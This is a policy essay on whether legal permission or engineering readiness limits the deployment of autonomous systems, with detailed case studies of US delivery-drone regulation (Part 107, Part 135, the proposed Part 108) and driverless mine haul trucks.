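# When the law, not the technology, sets the pace of autonomous machines and AI agents

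## How to tell a legal limit from a technical one

A system operates autonomously when it does a job with no human watching each action and ready to take over. Delivery drones, driverless mine trucks and robotaxis can work this way, as can some AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. In many places, a company needs approval from a public authority before it can legally run such a system. Engineers therefore have to make the system reliable and the company has to get permission, and either can happen last.

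Legal and technical limits can look alike from the outside, since in both cases nothing is on the road. A company that has a finished machine but is still waiting for a permit has a legal problem, while one that has a permit but whose machine can't cope with rain has a technical problem, even if it publicly blames regulation. The binding limit is the one whose removal would bring deployment forward.

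### Prior permission and the open default

The law can require prior permission for an activity, which makes it unlawful until an authority approves it. It can also apply an open default, where the activity is lawful unless a specific law forbids it and whoever causes harm is liable afterwards. In the United States, a company needs prior permission to sell a new heart valve but not to sell a new spreadsheet.

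People often confuse the two defaults, legal unless prohibited and illegal unless permitted. In the early 2010s, newspapers and Wikipedia described self-driving cars as illegal on most American roads. Smith (2013), in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, reviewed international, federal and state law and found nothing that categorically prohibited automated driving. He wrote that an invention "is not illegal simply because it is new". On his reading, Nevada had regulated automated cars, by requiring special registration of the car and its operator, rather than legalised them as the press reported. Neighbouring Arizona, where a similar bill failed, had no such requirement. But when nothing explicitly permits a technology, a cautious company may hold back because it is only "probably legal". Smith found grounds for doubt in a 1949 road treaty under which every vehicle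 must have a driver able to control it, and in a New York rule that drivers keep one hand on the wheel.

A new technology can also need advance approval because it resembles an older one that does. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that American rules on pilot certification and vehicle controls were written for human operators, and that medical device review was designed for products that stay the same after sale.

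Between an open default and a ban there is a good deal of room. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an agency's discretionary grant of permission, reviewable by courts, to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. An agency writes a general permit once, for a whole category of activity, and anyone who fits the category may go ahead unless the agency withdraws its approval. It grants a specific permit to one applicant after studying that applicant's facts, and until then the applicant may do nothing. For autonomous systems, permission usually takes one of these forms:

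- A general rule sets conditions in advance and covers everyone who meets them.
- A waiver or exemption is case-by-case permission to depart from a general rule. A drone company might seek one to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the pilot cannot see the aircraft directly, or to fly without visual observers, the people on the ground who watch the sky for the pilot.
- An operator certificate belongs to a company, whose staff and procedures the authority has examined.
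- A product clearance belongs to the thing on sale. For medical devices it follows premarket review, a regulator's check of the device before it may be sold.
- Under notification, a company tells the authority what it plans and proceeds unless the authority steps in.

A regulatory sandbox is a temporary arrangement alongside these: a supervised programme that suspends certain rules for named participants for a limited time.

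The form of legal permission can matter as much as the requirement to get it. A company that needs a new waiver for every site will spread far more slowly than one that works under a general rule, even though both have permission. Biber and Ruhl add that much of the cost of applying is fixed, so it burdens small firms most, and that renewal is easier for a firm that has applied before. They see a case for specific permits where the risks or benefits are large and conditions tailored to the applicant can change them.

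An activity that the law allows may still need private permission, which is consent that a manufacturer, platform, insurer, union or customer can withhold. For example, an airline can block an AI agent from booking a flight on its website even if no statute prohibits the booking.

### A model of the deployment date

Call the year in which a system can do a job reliably its capability date, and the year in which a company may lawfully use it for that job in a given place its permission date. Then:

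deployment date = later of (capability date, permission date) + time to roll out

Where permission comes last, the time between the two dates is the permission gap.

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a driverless street sweeper for a city that requires a permit. Once the machine is both reliable and lawful, the company needs two years to put its fleet on the streets.

| Case | Machine reliable | Permit granted | Sweepers in service |
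|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2026 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Engineering finishes two years sooner | 2024 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Permit comes three years sooner | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Permit comes six years sooner | 2026 | 2024 | 2028 |
| A harder machine to build | 2031 | 2027 | 2033 |
| Harder machine, permit four years sooner | 2031 | 2023 | 2033 |
| Harder machine, engineering two years sooner | 2029 | 2027 | 2031 |

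In the starting case, the permit determines when service starts. Better engineering would not bring the sweepers into service any sooner and would only widen the permission gap from four years to six. An earlier permit brings service forward by the same number of years until the machine becomes the limit, so moving the permit date up by six years gains only four years of service. With the harder machine, even abolishing the permit would not put sweepers on the streets before 2033.

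The two dates often depend on each other, although the model treats them as independent. An authority may refuse to decide until it has evidence that the machine works. If the city's review starts when the sweeper is reliable and takes four years, finishing the engineering two years sooner also brings the permit and the service two years sooner, and only the four years of review count as legal delay. The law can also slow the engineering. A company that may not test on public streets learns slowly, and investors who expect a long wait for a permit may never pay for the engineering. The machine is then unready partly because of the law, but comparing the dates would attribute the delay to engineering alone.

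The date a vehicle becomes capable also depends on what "reliably" means. Smith asked whether an automated vehicle need only perform as well as a reasonable human driver, or whether governments, courts and consumers would expect more. A company that aims to match human drivers and a regulator that demands twice their safety will give different dates for when the same car is capable.

The time to roll out covers everything else, including factories, insurance, private permission and customers. If the sweeper costs more than the worker it replaces, the roll-out may never finish. While a permit is pending, it is easy to mistake an unprofitable business for one that the law is holding up.

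### Four tests of which limit binds

Development economists face a similar problem when they ask why a poor country fails to grow. Many things are wrong at once, and fixing most of them would achieve little. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) systematised a method for finding the constraint that most limits growth. According to *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022), a constraint is probably binding if its shadow price is high (roughly, what people would pay to loosen it a little), if changes in it produce large changes in the outcome, if people are trying to get round it, and if those it affects least do best. Any evidence can be used, even anecdotes, as long as it fits a coherent causal story. The four tests below apply the same reasoning to autonomous systems.

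If a kind of machine is in use where the law requires no permission and absent where it does, the law is a likely reason. Coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, are fairly easy to compare because the patients and products are similar in Europe and the United States. For years the European Union required makers to show that a stent was safe, while the United States required proof that it was both safe and effective. According to Penn LDI's *Slow and Steady Wins Race*, a summary of research by the economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town, Europeans got more products and got them earlier. About 85% of the stents on the American market had a published clinical trial behind them, against 20% in Europe. Mobile machines are harder to compare because the country that requires no permission may also have wide dry roads, wages high enough to make replacing a driver worthwhile, keener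 customers or courts that award smaller damages.

Comparing one company's operations under two regulators keeps the product the same, as when a robotaxi company carries passengers in one American state and waits for a permit in the next. But the company chose where to start. It may have picked the easier streets, the richer customers or the lighter liability, and would have done so even under identical laws. It may also have stayed out of the harder place because it knew the machine would fail there. A complete application that an authority has left pending is much better evidence of a legal limit than the company's absence alone.

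**What happens after a rule changes** can be studied within a single place, and the best evidence again comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes, with the strictest review for Class III. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that the FDA moved to a lighter class with types that it left alone. After the change, new technologies increased in number and quality, especially from smaller and less experienced firms, and more companies entered the market. Fiedler gives figures in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*. After a move from Class III to Class II, patents rose by 15 a year from a base of 8, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. After a move from Class II to Class I, patents rose by 7 a year from a base of 19, though this estimate is noisier.

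The rise in patents also matters for the model, because it means permission rules affected how much companies invented as well as how soon finished products reached buyers. But these devices were already established, and regulators tend to relax a rule once a technology has matured. Capability and permission can therefore improve together, and demand or wages may shift in the same years. Liability also makes the effect of a rule change harder to interpret, since a company exempt from review may still hold back for fear of lawsuits. If removing a rule changes nothing, even after a reasonable time for roll-out, the rule probably was not binding.

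One test is whether companies use all the permission they hold. If a company is licensed for 500 vehicles but runs only 60, something other than the cap is limiting it. A company that runs all 500 and has asked for more is probably limited by the law. Unused permission doesn't prove that the technology is the limit, however. The company may have received its licence only last month, it may have few customers, or its lawyers may fear the first serious crash. The law can also still be the limit if the permit's conditions are too expensive to meet, such as a requirement to pay an observer for every machine when that may cost more than the machine saves.

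The limit may be both legal and technical. Lippolis reports an objection from the economist Francisco Rodriguez, who asked why a government should remove one whole constraint when it could halve two. A driverless vehicle may likewise need a somewhat looser rule and a somewhat better sensor. Critics of the growth method also doubt that it can foresee constraints that appear later. Similarly, a company may discover only after obtaining its permit that few people want the service.

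### Four kinds of displacement

Displacement is when a company deploys an autonomous system somewhere else, or in another form, because the use it prefers needs permission. The company can go to another country, or to another state where states make the rules. It can move to private land, such as a mine, where rules for public roads may not apply. It can choose a lesser task, such as selling software that writes up a doctor's notes when software that diagnoses would need review. Or it can keep the task and add a person to supervise, such as a visual observer or a safety driver who can take control of the vehicle. The company then gives up autonomous operation, and usually much of the saving in labour.

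The law has displaced a company's work only if the company chose another use because the law blocked the one it preferred. Companies tend to start with easier jobs even without legal limits. An autonomous truck in a mine doesn't have to avoid cyclists, and a doctor can catch mistakes in notes drafted by AI. The case for displacement is stronger if the company had sought permission for its preferred use, and stronger still if it returns to that use once it gets permission.

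A company's threat to leave the country is weak evidence of a legal limit. In October 2016 the start-up Comma.ai cancelled a $999 kit that would have given ordinary cars some self-driving ability, after the federal road-safety agency warned the company to delay sales. Its founder, George Hotz, announced on Twitter, "Hello from Shenzhen, China." About a month later the company released the code for free, reasoning that the agency regulates products for sale, not open-source software. Technology Liberation Front's *Innovation Arbitrage, Technological Civil Disobedience & Spontaneous Deregulation* (2016), an essay by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, uses the story as an example of how companies can play one government off against another. Thierer admitted that he had no idea whether Hotz would follow through.

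### Thierer's argument and the reply to it

Thierer has done much to spread the idea that permission sets the pace of technology. His *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), written at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, starts from the "permission question" of whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy something new. The precautionary principle, as he defines it, disallows an innovation until its developers can prove that it will do no harm, while permissionless innovation allows it by default and addresses problems as they arise. He does not rule out precaution, but he puts the burden of proof on those who want it and asks them for a cost-benefit analysis.

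His reasons are partly about learning and partly about law. He argues that trial and error teaches things no forecast can, and that people have repeatedly adapted to disruptive inventions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the legal case at length, arguing that compensation for harm, freedom of contract, due process and criminal penalties are as well suited to today's technology as they were to earlier technology.

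Thierer also distinguishes technologies "born free", which no existing law or agency governs, from those "born in captivity", which arrive under rules written for something else. In the interview *When Innovation Breaks Rules*, he classes drones as born in captivity because aviation regulators already existed. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, he said that personal computing and the internet were largely born free and asked which AI would be. The contrast is suggestive, but it does not separate the effects of law from those of engineering, because websites were also cheap to build and, unlike drones, cannot fall on people when they fail.

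His best-known numbers have a similar problem. In the Technology Liberation Front essay, he cites an estimate, made with his colleague Caleb Watney, that an approval process that slowed the deployment of automated vehicles by 5% would lead to 15,500 additional deaths over 31 years. A 25% slowdown would lead to 112,400 over 40 years. They assumed these delays rather than measuring them. They also assumed that the vehicles would be safer than human drivers and that the technology would be ready by a given date.

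Defenders of prior review reply that it prevents harm no lawsuit can undo. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, in a piece from the University at Buffalo (2019), accepts this for the environment and public health, where damage is easier to avoid than to clean up, but he thinks most new technologies do nothing so irreversible. Liability also deters only if the penalties are large enough to matter to the firm, and the AI Now Institute notes that many AI firms have grown so large that penalties may not deter them.

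They also argue that review earns trust, and the stent research on this point is more awkward for Thierer. An earlier version of *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* found that without the information from regulatory testing, risk "shuts down the market". In the published version, Grennan and Town (2020) estimated that American policy was indistinguishable from the policy that maximises total benefit, even after counting delays, and that Europe could gain from more testing. In an article for the London School of Economics, they put the best length of premarket trials at least 16 to 17 months above the old European requirement. Grennan and Town warn against stretching results on stents to other products. Still, if buyers need review before they will trust a machine, abolishing review would bring the permission date forward but lengthen the roll-out, perhaps by more time than it saved.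 A permission gap therefore measures how long permission took but doesn't show whether that time was wasted.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In slides on his deregulation study, Rogers calls advance review compelling for high-risk, radical technologies but says its benefit is less clear for established or low-risk ones. His paper found no increase in severe adverse events after deregulation and suggests that standards and liability had taken over the role of review. Fiedler, however, describes the estimates on adverse events as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy. Thierer concedes, in Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as its critics suggest.

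A technology that starts out unregulated may not stay that way. In May 2026, a couple of months after the Trump administration proposed a light-touch framework for AI, some of its officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026).

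## Delivery drones: United States flight rules and the move abroad

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controlled American airspace long before anyone proposed delivering parcels by drone, which is why Thierer counts drones among the technologies "born in captivity". A delivery drone carries a few pounds from a shop or a medical store, lowers or drops them at the destination and returns. To compete with a van, it must fly well beyond its pilot's sight, and one employee must be able to oversee many aircraft. American law restricted both. The restrictions also reflected an engineering problem, because pilots of small planes and helicopters avoid collisions at low altitude largely by looking out of the window, and a drone has no pilot on board to do this.

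### Exemptions, Part 107 and waivers

At first the FAA treated any commercial drone flight as unlawful without its approval. A 2012 statute let the government excuse particular operators from the usual aircraft certification. The first of these "Section 333" exemptions, which the timeline in the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) dates to 2014, went to film companies. Soon there were more requests than the staff could handle. In 2015 the agency simplified its process, and its rate of granting exemptions rose more than fivefold in a month, as the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in *FAA Oversight of UAS Final Report* (2016). Drone technology had not improved that much in a month, so the limit on these applicants was legal, although most of them wanted to take pictures or inspect things rather than deliver parcels.

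Part 107, the FAA's rule for small commercial drones, replaced most of this paperwork in 2016. A pilot who passes a written test may fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for business without seeking approval for each job, which makes the rule a general permit in Biber and Ruhl's sense. The pilot must keep the drone in sight, watch the airspace around it and give way to every other aircraft. These conditions were workable for roof inspectors and wedding photographers but not for delivery companies, because a small drone becomes hard to see after about half a mile.

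To fly farther, an operator could ask the FAA to waive the sight rule. The agency may agree if it finds that the flight can be made safely, and the applicant has to explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. For years most applicants failed. An early inspector general's review, in the department's *Audit Reports*, found that the FAA had turned down 73% of requests for operational waivers, which cover flights over people as well as BVLOS flights. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, Michael Robbins, who heads the trade group AUVSI, estimated the approval rate at 9% in 2023 and 19% in 2024 while arguing for a new rule.

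Refusals on that scale could mean that the drones were not safe enough, or that applicants did not know what the FAA wanted to see. The auditors partly blamed the agency's trouble explaining why it refused applications. They also warned that operators might keep flying without approval, which would be one sign that the rule was constraining them.

Most delivery companies could not rely on a waiver, because Part 107 does not let the FAA waive the sight rule for anyone who carries other people's goods for pay. To deliver beyond the pilot's sight, these companies need an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter airlines and small air-freight firms. The FAA examines each company's manuals, training and maintenance, and the company must seek exemptions from requirements that make no sense without a cockpit, such as carrying the flight manual on board. Wing, a drone company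 owned by Google's parent Alphabet, received the first such certificate for drones in 2019.

The inspector general audited the FAA's handling of BVLOS flights again in 2025. By then the agency had issued six of these certificates to delivery companies, and the average processing time had fallen from two and a half years to between six and eight months, according to McNabb's account of the audit, *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (2025). The FAA strategy report gives the number of certificates as seven. Much of the early wait probably came from both sides working out how to fit a drone into rules for airlines, and later applicants did not have to repeat all of that work.

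Even a certified carrier usually had to post visual observers along the route. The FAA began to relax this condition in 2023. That year it invited comments on requests from Phoenix Air Unmanned, uAvionix, UPS Flight Forward and Zipline, a Californian company already delivering medical supplies in Africa, as reported in FLYING Magazine's *FAA Eyes Beyond Visual Line of Sight Approvals for 4 More Firms*. All four received exemptions within months. In July 2024 the agency let several companies fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in the same airspace in North Texas. They keep their drones apart with UAS traffic management (UTM), shared software through which each operator files its planned routes.

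### Part 108 and the question of who gives way

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule that would replace this case-by-case system. It would cover flights up to 400 feet above the ground by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). The trade site DroneXL describes the rest of the design. There would be two levels of approval and five categories of operation, depending on how many people live under the flight path. Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company, which would train its own staff under FAA audit. Drones would take off from controlled-access sites that the FAA had approved in advance. Companies would therefore still need prior permission, but they would get it once for a type of operation rather than for every place and route.

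The most disputed provision reverses an old principle. Under Part 107 a drone yields to everyone. Under the proposal a Part 108 drone would have what FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) calls "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft". The crewed aircraft would keep priority in four situations:

- It is broadcasting its position, either by ADS-B Out, a transmitter that sends out an aircraft's GPS position about once a second, or by an approved alternative.
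- It is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports.
- It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is over the most densely populated category of land.

Suppose a glider without an electrical system and a delivery drone with an ADS-B receiver are flying toward each other at 300 feet over farmland. The glider sends no signal, so the receiver cannot detect it. Under current rules the drone must still give way, so its operator needs another sensor or an observer on the ground. Under the proposal, the glider pilot would have to give way to the drone, which is small and very hard to see from a cockpit. The drone company would no longer need an expensive sensor, but neither aircraft would be better able to detect the other.

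No cheap sensor yet detects other aircraft reliably. For *Transforming Aviation* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 25 aviation bodies and companies about the options. Drone operators considered ADS-B the most effective, and most of the BVLOS waivers the FAA had approved relied on it. It misses aircraft that do not broadcast, including gliders, many crop dusters and some helicopters, and hills can block the signal at low altitude. Cameras confuse aircraft with birds. Microphones can pick up a propeller, but also wind and motorway traffic. Ground radar works at night, but its range is short and it is hard to move. Extra sensors also add weight, so the drone does more damage if it hits something.

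Still, the technology was good enough for some operators. One company that GAO interviewed had FAA approval to combine ADS-B with acoustic sensors, and its drones could avoid a detected aircraft without human help.

The burden could fall on crewed aircraft instead. If every plane and glider below 500 feet had to broadcast its position, a light receiver on each drone would detect nearly all of them. The FAA considered such a requirement and dropped it because of the cost to pilots. It hopes for a cheap portable transmitter, but no manufacturer has adopted the performance standard it wrote for a simple beacon, partly because of development costs. Government tests of portable ADS-B units in 2024 found that the unit's location in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's construction could weaken the signal. Some pilots also object to being trackable.

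In March 2022, an advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft without transmitters yield to drones. The FAA told GAO that the committee gave too little consideration to whether such aircraft could give way, and to police and military flights that are allowed to switch their transmitters off. The FAA then included a version of the recommendation in its own proposal, and more than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed it. Pilot organisations opposed the change over safety and cost, while the drone industry generally supported the wider permissions, according to FLYING Magazine's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Drone Comments*. In January 2026, the agency reopened the docket for 14 days for comments on this topic and the related equipment, and it declined to extend that period, according to AVweb's *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period*.

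The FAA has missed two deadlines for its Part 108 rule. A 2024 statute required a proposal by September of that year, but the agency published it eleven months late. An executive order of June 2025 then called for a final rule within 240 days, by 1 February 2026. The statute separately gives the agency 16 months from the proposal, until 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the final rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July.

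The long government shutdown of 2025 and a reopened comment period delayed the drone rule, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Transportation Department, told an industry event that the secretary had also wanted a full discussion before tying the rule to today's technology, and did not want to protect the companies already in the market. Shortly before Meachum spoke, Keller Cliffton, Zipline's chief executive, had warned that investors will not commit money while the rules are uncertain. DroneXL calls the mixing of drones with aircraft that do not broadcast their position "a physics and equipage problem" and rejects the view that the delay is just paperwork.

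Detecting a silent aircraft, such as a glider, cheaply is a technical problem, but how much of it a drone company has to solve depends on the right-of-way rule and on what equipment other aircraft must carry. By changing these rules, a regulator can make a drone count as capable years sooner without anyone improving the drone. Whether that is wise depends on how often drones and gliders meet, and routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) are still too new to provide a good estimate.

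The general rule might also take permission away from some operators. Part 108 as proposed would end BVLOS waivers under Part 107, and small firms that fly their drones by hand fear they would have to buy highly automated systems to keep operating. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports a similar complaint from operators at an industry meeting, who said that some of the proposed conditions are stricter than those of the waivers they already hold, so the present system, though slow, allows them more.

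### The BEYOND flights and their observers

The best evidence of how companies used permission to fly comes from BEYOND, a programme the FAA launched in October 2020 to help drone operators move from waivers to standing rules. Its eight lead participants, including local governments and the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma, brought in companies as partners. The inspector general's 2025 audit counted more than 44,000 flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in the programme. Operators flew without a visual observer on fewer than 763 of them, about 2%.

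An observer does roughly the same job for a drone as a safety driver does for a robotaxi, and costs about as much. By the definition used here, nearly all these flights were supervised rather than autonomous. Several lead participants told the auditors that observers undermined the savings that made flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) attractive.

The audit suggests that FAA rules were only part of the reason drone operators kept using observers. As McNabb reports, the programme set six operational targets, and participants met or exceeded only one. One of the six was to complete eight BVLOS flights without an observer in a single month and to increase the number in later months. Three of the eight lead participants partly met it, and only one achieved BVLOS flights without observers at scale. All eight said that technical difficulties and the lack of UTM held them back, and four complained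 that the targets did not suit their operations. UTM was scarce partly because suppliers needed the FAA's approval, and the agency accepted its first outside supplier only in May 2024.

The 2% figure is also less reliable than it looks. FAA records listed observers on one operator's BVLOS flights, but the operator told the auditors it had flown them without observers, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The auditors also found that the FAA had filed operators under the wrong programme. Two participants accounted for 95% of all BVLOS flights in BEYOND, so an error about one large operator could change the percentage substantially.

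The audit found no flights without observers in two other partnership programmes, which together logged 85,753 flights, 94% of them beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). This seems to conflict with the 2023 exemptions that let Zipline and others fly without observers, unless flights under those exemptions fell outside the programmes or the period the auditors examined.

The programme was also supposed to inform the general rule. The Department of Transportation says the programme's data did so, but the auditors found that the FAA was not using comprehensive flight data in its rulemaking. If a regulator asks for evidence before it will write a rule, then makes little use of the evidence companies collect, more flights under waivers will not bring the rule any sooner.

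### Why the published counts differ

Industry and government publish very different totals for permissions to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), mostly because they count different things. The auditors reported 190 waivers, the trade group AUVSI 203 in one year, and GAO more than 1,000.

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | By October 2024 | BVLOS waivers in the inspector general's audit, covering 134 operators |
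| 203 | During 2024 | BVLOS waivers among the 809 Part 107 waivers in AUVSI's count |
| Over 1,000 | By December 2025 | BVLOS waivers to companies, public safety bodies and individuals, according to GAO |
| 26,870 | 2023 | "Approvals" for BVLOS operations, up from 1,229 in 2020; probably flights or operations, not documents |
| Over 44,000 | BEYOND, up to the audit's cut-off | BVLOS flights |
| 48,383 | BEYOND, whole first phase | BVLOS flights, out of 70,563 flights in all |

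The first two rows can't both be complete totals of the same thing, since operators could hardly have received 203 waivers in 2024 alone if they had received only 190 since Part 107 began. The auditors may have counted only waivers then in force, or left out some kinds that AUVSI included. The rise to more than 1,000 a year later is probably due largely to police and fire departments. Unmanned Aerial Online (2026), a trade site, reports that the FAA has cleared over 1,000 agencies for BVLOS flights by first responders. We can infer little about parcel delivery from those waivers.

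The figure of 26,870 causes the most confusion because it looks like a count of permits. Neither published account of the audit defines it. Unmanned Airspace adds that the forecast for 2027 was over a million, and no agency could expect to issue that many waivers and certificates. The forecast would make sense if it counted each approved flight or operation. If so, activity grew more than twentyfold in three years under a system that had issued a few hundred permissions.

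### Amazon and Zipline go abroad

The complaint that American rules drive drones out of the country goes back to Amazon. In March 2015 its vice president for public policy, Paul Misener, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had just approved one of Amazon's drones for outdoor testing. The approval covered a particular model and had taken so long that the model was obsolete. Amazon no longer flew it and was testing newer designs overseas. Misener asked the FAA to approve categories of drone instead, so that engineers could change a design without applying again.

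Misener's example shows how requiring prior permission can slow engineering, because a company that improves its aircraft every few months gains little from a permit for last year's version. He was lobbying, however, and the FAA approved tests of newer Amazon drones a few weeks later. Amazon moved the work to another country for a reason it had stated publicly and backed with an application, which is much stronger evidence of displacement than a tweet from a founder in Shenzhen.

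Later events gave Amazon's case less support. In 2016 the British authorities let it test flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight, and that December it made its first delivery near Cambridge, in a trial with two customers. Although Britain had removed at least part of the legal obstacle, no regular service followed there in the next few years, either because the aircraft was not ready or because the business was not attractive enough. Amazon began drone deliveries to ordinary customers in late 2022, in California and Texas rather than Britain.

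Zipline went further and built its business abroad. In October 2016 it began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda with small fixed-wing aircraft that took off from a catapult and dropped packages by parachute. Rwanda did not allow drones by default, but its government gave Zipline permission quickly because it was also the customer. The country urgently needed the service, since blood spoils, hospitals cannot stock every type, and the roads are slow and hilly. A company might well have chosen Rwanda as its first market on commercial grounds alone.

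In Rwanda, Zipline had legal permission and a paid contract to supply 21 hospitals, but for the first nine months it served only one because its systems were not reliable enough to take on the others. The limit in that period was therefore technical. Experience from those flights then helped the company improve the system, so Rwanda's permission brought the engineering forward.

Zipline started in Rwanda in October 2016 and received its American exemption to fly without visual observers in September 2023, a permission gap of roughly seven years. Counting from mid-2017, when Zipline could expand beyond its first hospital, the gap is a little over six years.

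Both figures are upper bounds, because a permission gap begins only when the system can do the job reliably in the place concerned. American airspace has far more private planes and helicopters at low altitude than Rwanda's, and many do not broadcast their position. A drone that was reliable in Rwanda in 2017 could not detect a crop duster in Arkansas that was not broadcasting. Zipline addressed this with an array of microphones that detects other aircraft by sound, which it presented publicly in 2022. If the drones needed only that system to fly reliably in American airspace, the gap shrinks to little more than a year.

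The law may still be partly to blame for the delay before 2022. If the FAA had said clearly in 2017 what a drone must detect, and had let companies earn money from flights over empty country while they worked on it, Zipline might have built the microphones earlier. Because of this dependence between the two dates, described in the first section, the total delay caused by American rules could be longer than the year or so that a strict comparison gives, though it can't be measured from one company's history.

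American officials now also argue that flight rules push drone investment abroad. When he announced Part 108, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed complicated individual waivers for a lack of innovation, according to Rev's *Duffy Press Conference on Drones*. The FAA strategy report presents the new rule as a way to keep companies from shifting their investments to other countries.

### Farm drones

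Some drone work grew in the United States. The FAA counts more than 2,000 operators of agricultural drones, which mostly spray crops with pesticide or fertiliser. They far outnumber the seven air carriers, although a farm contractor with two drones is a much smaller business than Wing.

Drone spraying requires permission. Many spray drones exceed the 55-pound limit in Part 107, so their operators need an exemption, and by April 2024 the FAA had approved such exemptions for 38 models. Anyone who dispenses chemicals from the air also needs an agricultural operator's certificate. Farming was still an easy use for drones because the remaining rules hardly restricted it. The pilot can stand at the edge of the field and see the drone for much of the job. Few people live underneath, the farmer wants the aircraft there, and the drone does not have to keep flying to different addresses.

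Crop spraying is mostly a separate business with its own customers, rather than a fallback for contractors who wanted to make deliveries. It suited the technology as well as the law. The sight rule still limits spraying on large farms, and DroneXL lists spraying across whole fields among the uses that Part 108 would open up. Until then, someone has to watch from the edge of the field, so farm drones are mostly supervised machines too.

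### Crashes, noise and growth without the rule

The FAA's caution has a practical basis. In December 2024 two of Amazon's newest drones crashed at its test site in Oregon after their sensors misjudged the altitude in light rain. Amazon stopped deliveries for about two months while it changed the software. In October 2025 two of its drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other, and federal safety investigators opened an inquiry. Amazon had permission to fly on both occasions, so the technology rather than the law limited deliveries during the pauses that followed.

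The crane accident supports neither side of the right-of-way dispute, since no transmitter or rule about who yields would have helped. Drones also have to detect things that have recently appeared on the ground. Accidents like this are a good argument for letting companies expand in steps, but a weaker one for requiring observers everywhere, because an observer watching for planes a mile away may not notice a new crane beside the warehouse.

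Noise affects more people than crashes do. Residents of College Station, Texas, one of the first places where Amazon delivered by drone, complained about the sound for months. In 2024 Amazon asked the FAA for permission to more than double its daily flights there, and the mayor wrote to the agency to object. Amazon left the site in 2025. A city cannot control the airspace above it, but neighbours, landlords and local politicians can make a site unpleasant to keep, which is almost the same as refusing private permission. The inspector general's auditors were concerned that the FAA had stopped collecting data on community engagement. They argued that the agency can't tell how far people under the flight paths accept the flights without that data.

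The largest companies still expanded in 2026 without a general rule, using Part 135 certificates and exemptions that the FAA approved case by case. In January, Wing and the retailer Walmart announced plans to offer drone delivery from 150 more stores. Zipline announced services in Houston and Phoenix the same month, and Amazon kept adding sites around other cities.

Once the FAA had approved the first flights without observers and learned to process certificates in months, a company with enough lawyers, engineers and patience could build a network one approval at a time, even without the rule. The large operators used each approval as they received it and kept asking for more, which suggests that the law still limited how fast they could grow.

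The companies that managed this are unusual, however. Amazon and Alphabet are among the richest firms in the world, and Zipline had already done years of paid flying in Africa. Given the fixed costs of applying that Biber and Ruhl describe, case-by-case approval may have had little effect on the leaders by 2026 and still have kept out dozens of smaller firms that nobody has heard of. Meachum also worried about favouring incumbents, although the delay he was defending protects them too.

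The three companies' expansion does not prove that drone delivery is profitable, because each can afford to lose money for years in the hope of owning the market later. In Aviation Week's *Waypoint*, industry officials describe the coming rule, Part 108, as a starting point for commercial scale. If many small companies enter within a few years of the rule taking effect, the waiver system was holding them back. If the same three firms still dominate, aircraft prices, weak demand or neighbours' objections will be a better explanation.

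## Driverless haul trucks on mine sites

A mine owner can require every vehicle on the site to broadcast its position and can turn away any driver who refuses. This control is a large part of why driverless trucks have hauled ore and waste rock out of open-pit mines since 2008. The FAA decided not to require low-flying aircraft to broadcast their positions.

A haul truck drives the same few kilometres between a digger and a crusher or dump, day and night. To automate the job, the mine surveys its haul roads, loading areas and dumps to make a digital map, and the truck locates itself on the map by satellite positioning. Dispatch software in a control room sends each truck a destination, a route and a speed over the mine's wireless network, and avoids assigning two trucks the same stretch of road at once. Diggers and crewed vehicles carry positioning equipment so that they also appear on the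 map. Sensors on the truck detect obstacles that aren't on the map. If the truck meets one, or loses its connection, it stops and waits for someone to resolve the problem. A few people supervise the whole fleet rather than individual trucks, so this counts as autonomous operation.

Most of the things that make a city street difficult for driverless vehicles are absent from a mine pit, or the mine's owner can remove them. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises mines to separate driverless trucks from crewed vehicles where possible, control who enters the area where the trucks operate, and consider building separate roads for light vehicles. The mine can also stop work in bad weather. A truck that stops when something goes wrong loses some production, but stopping is safer on a haul road than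 in the fast lane of a motorway.
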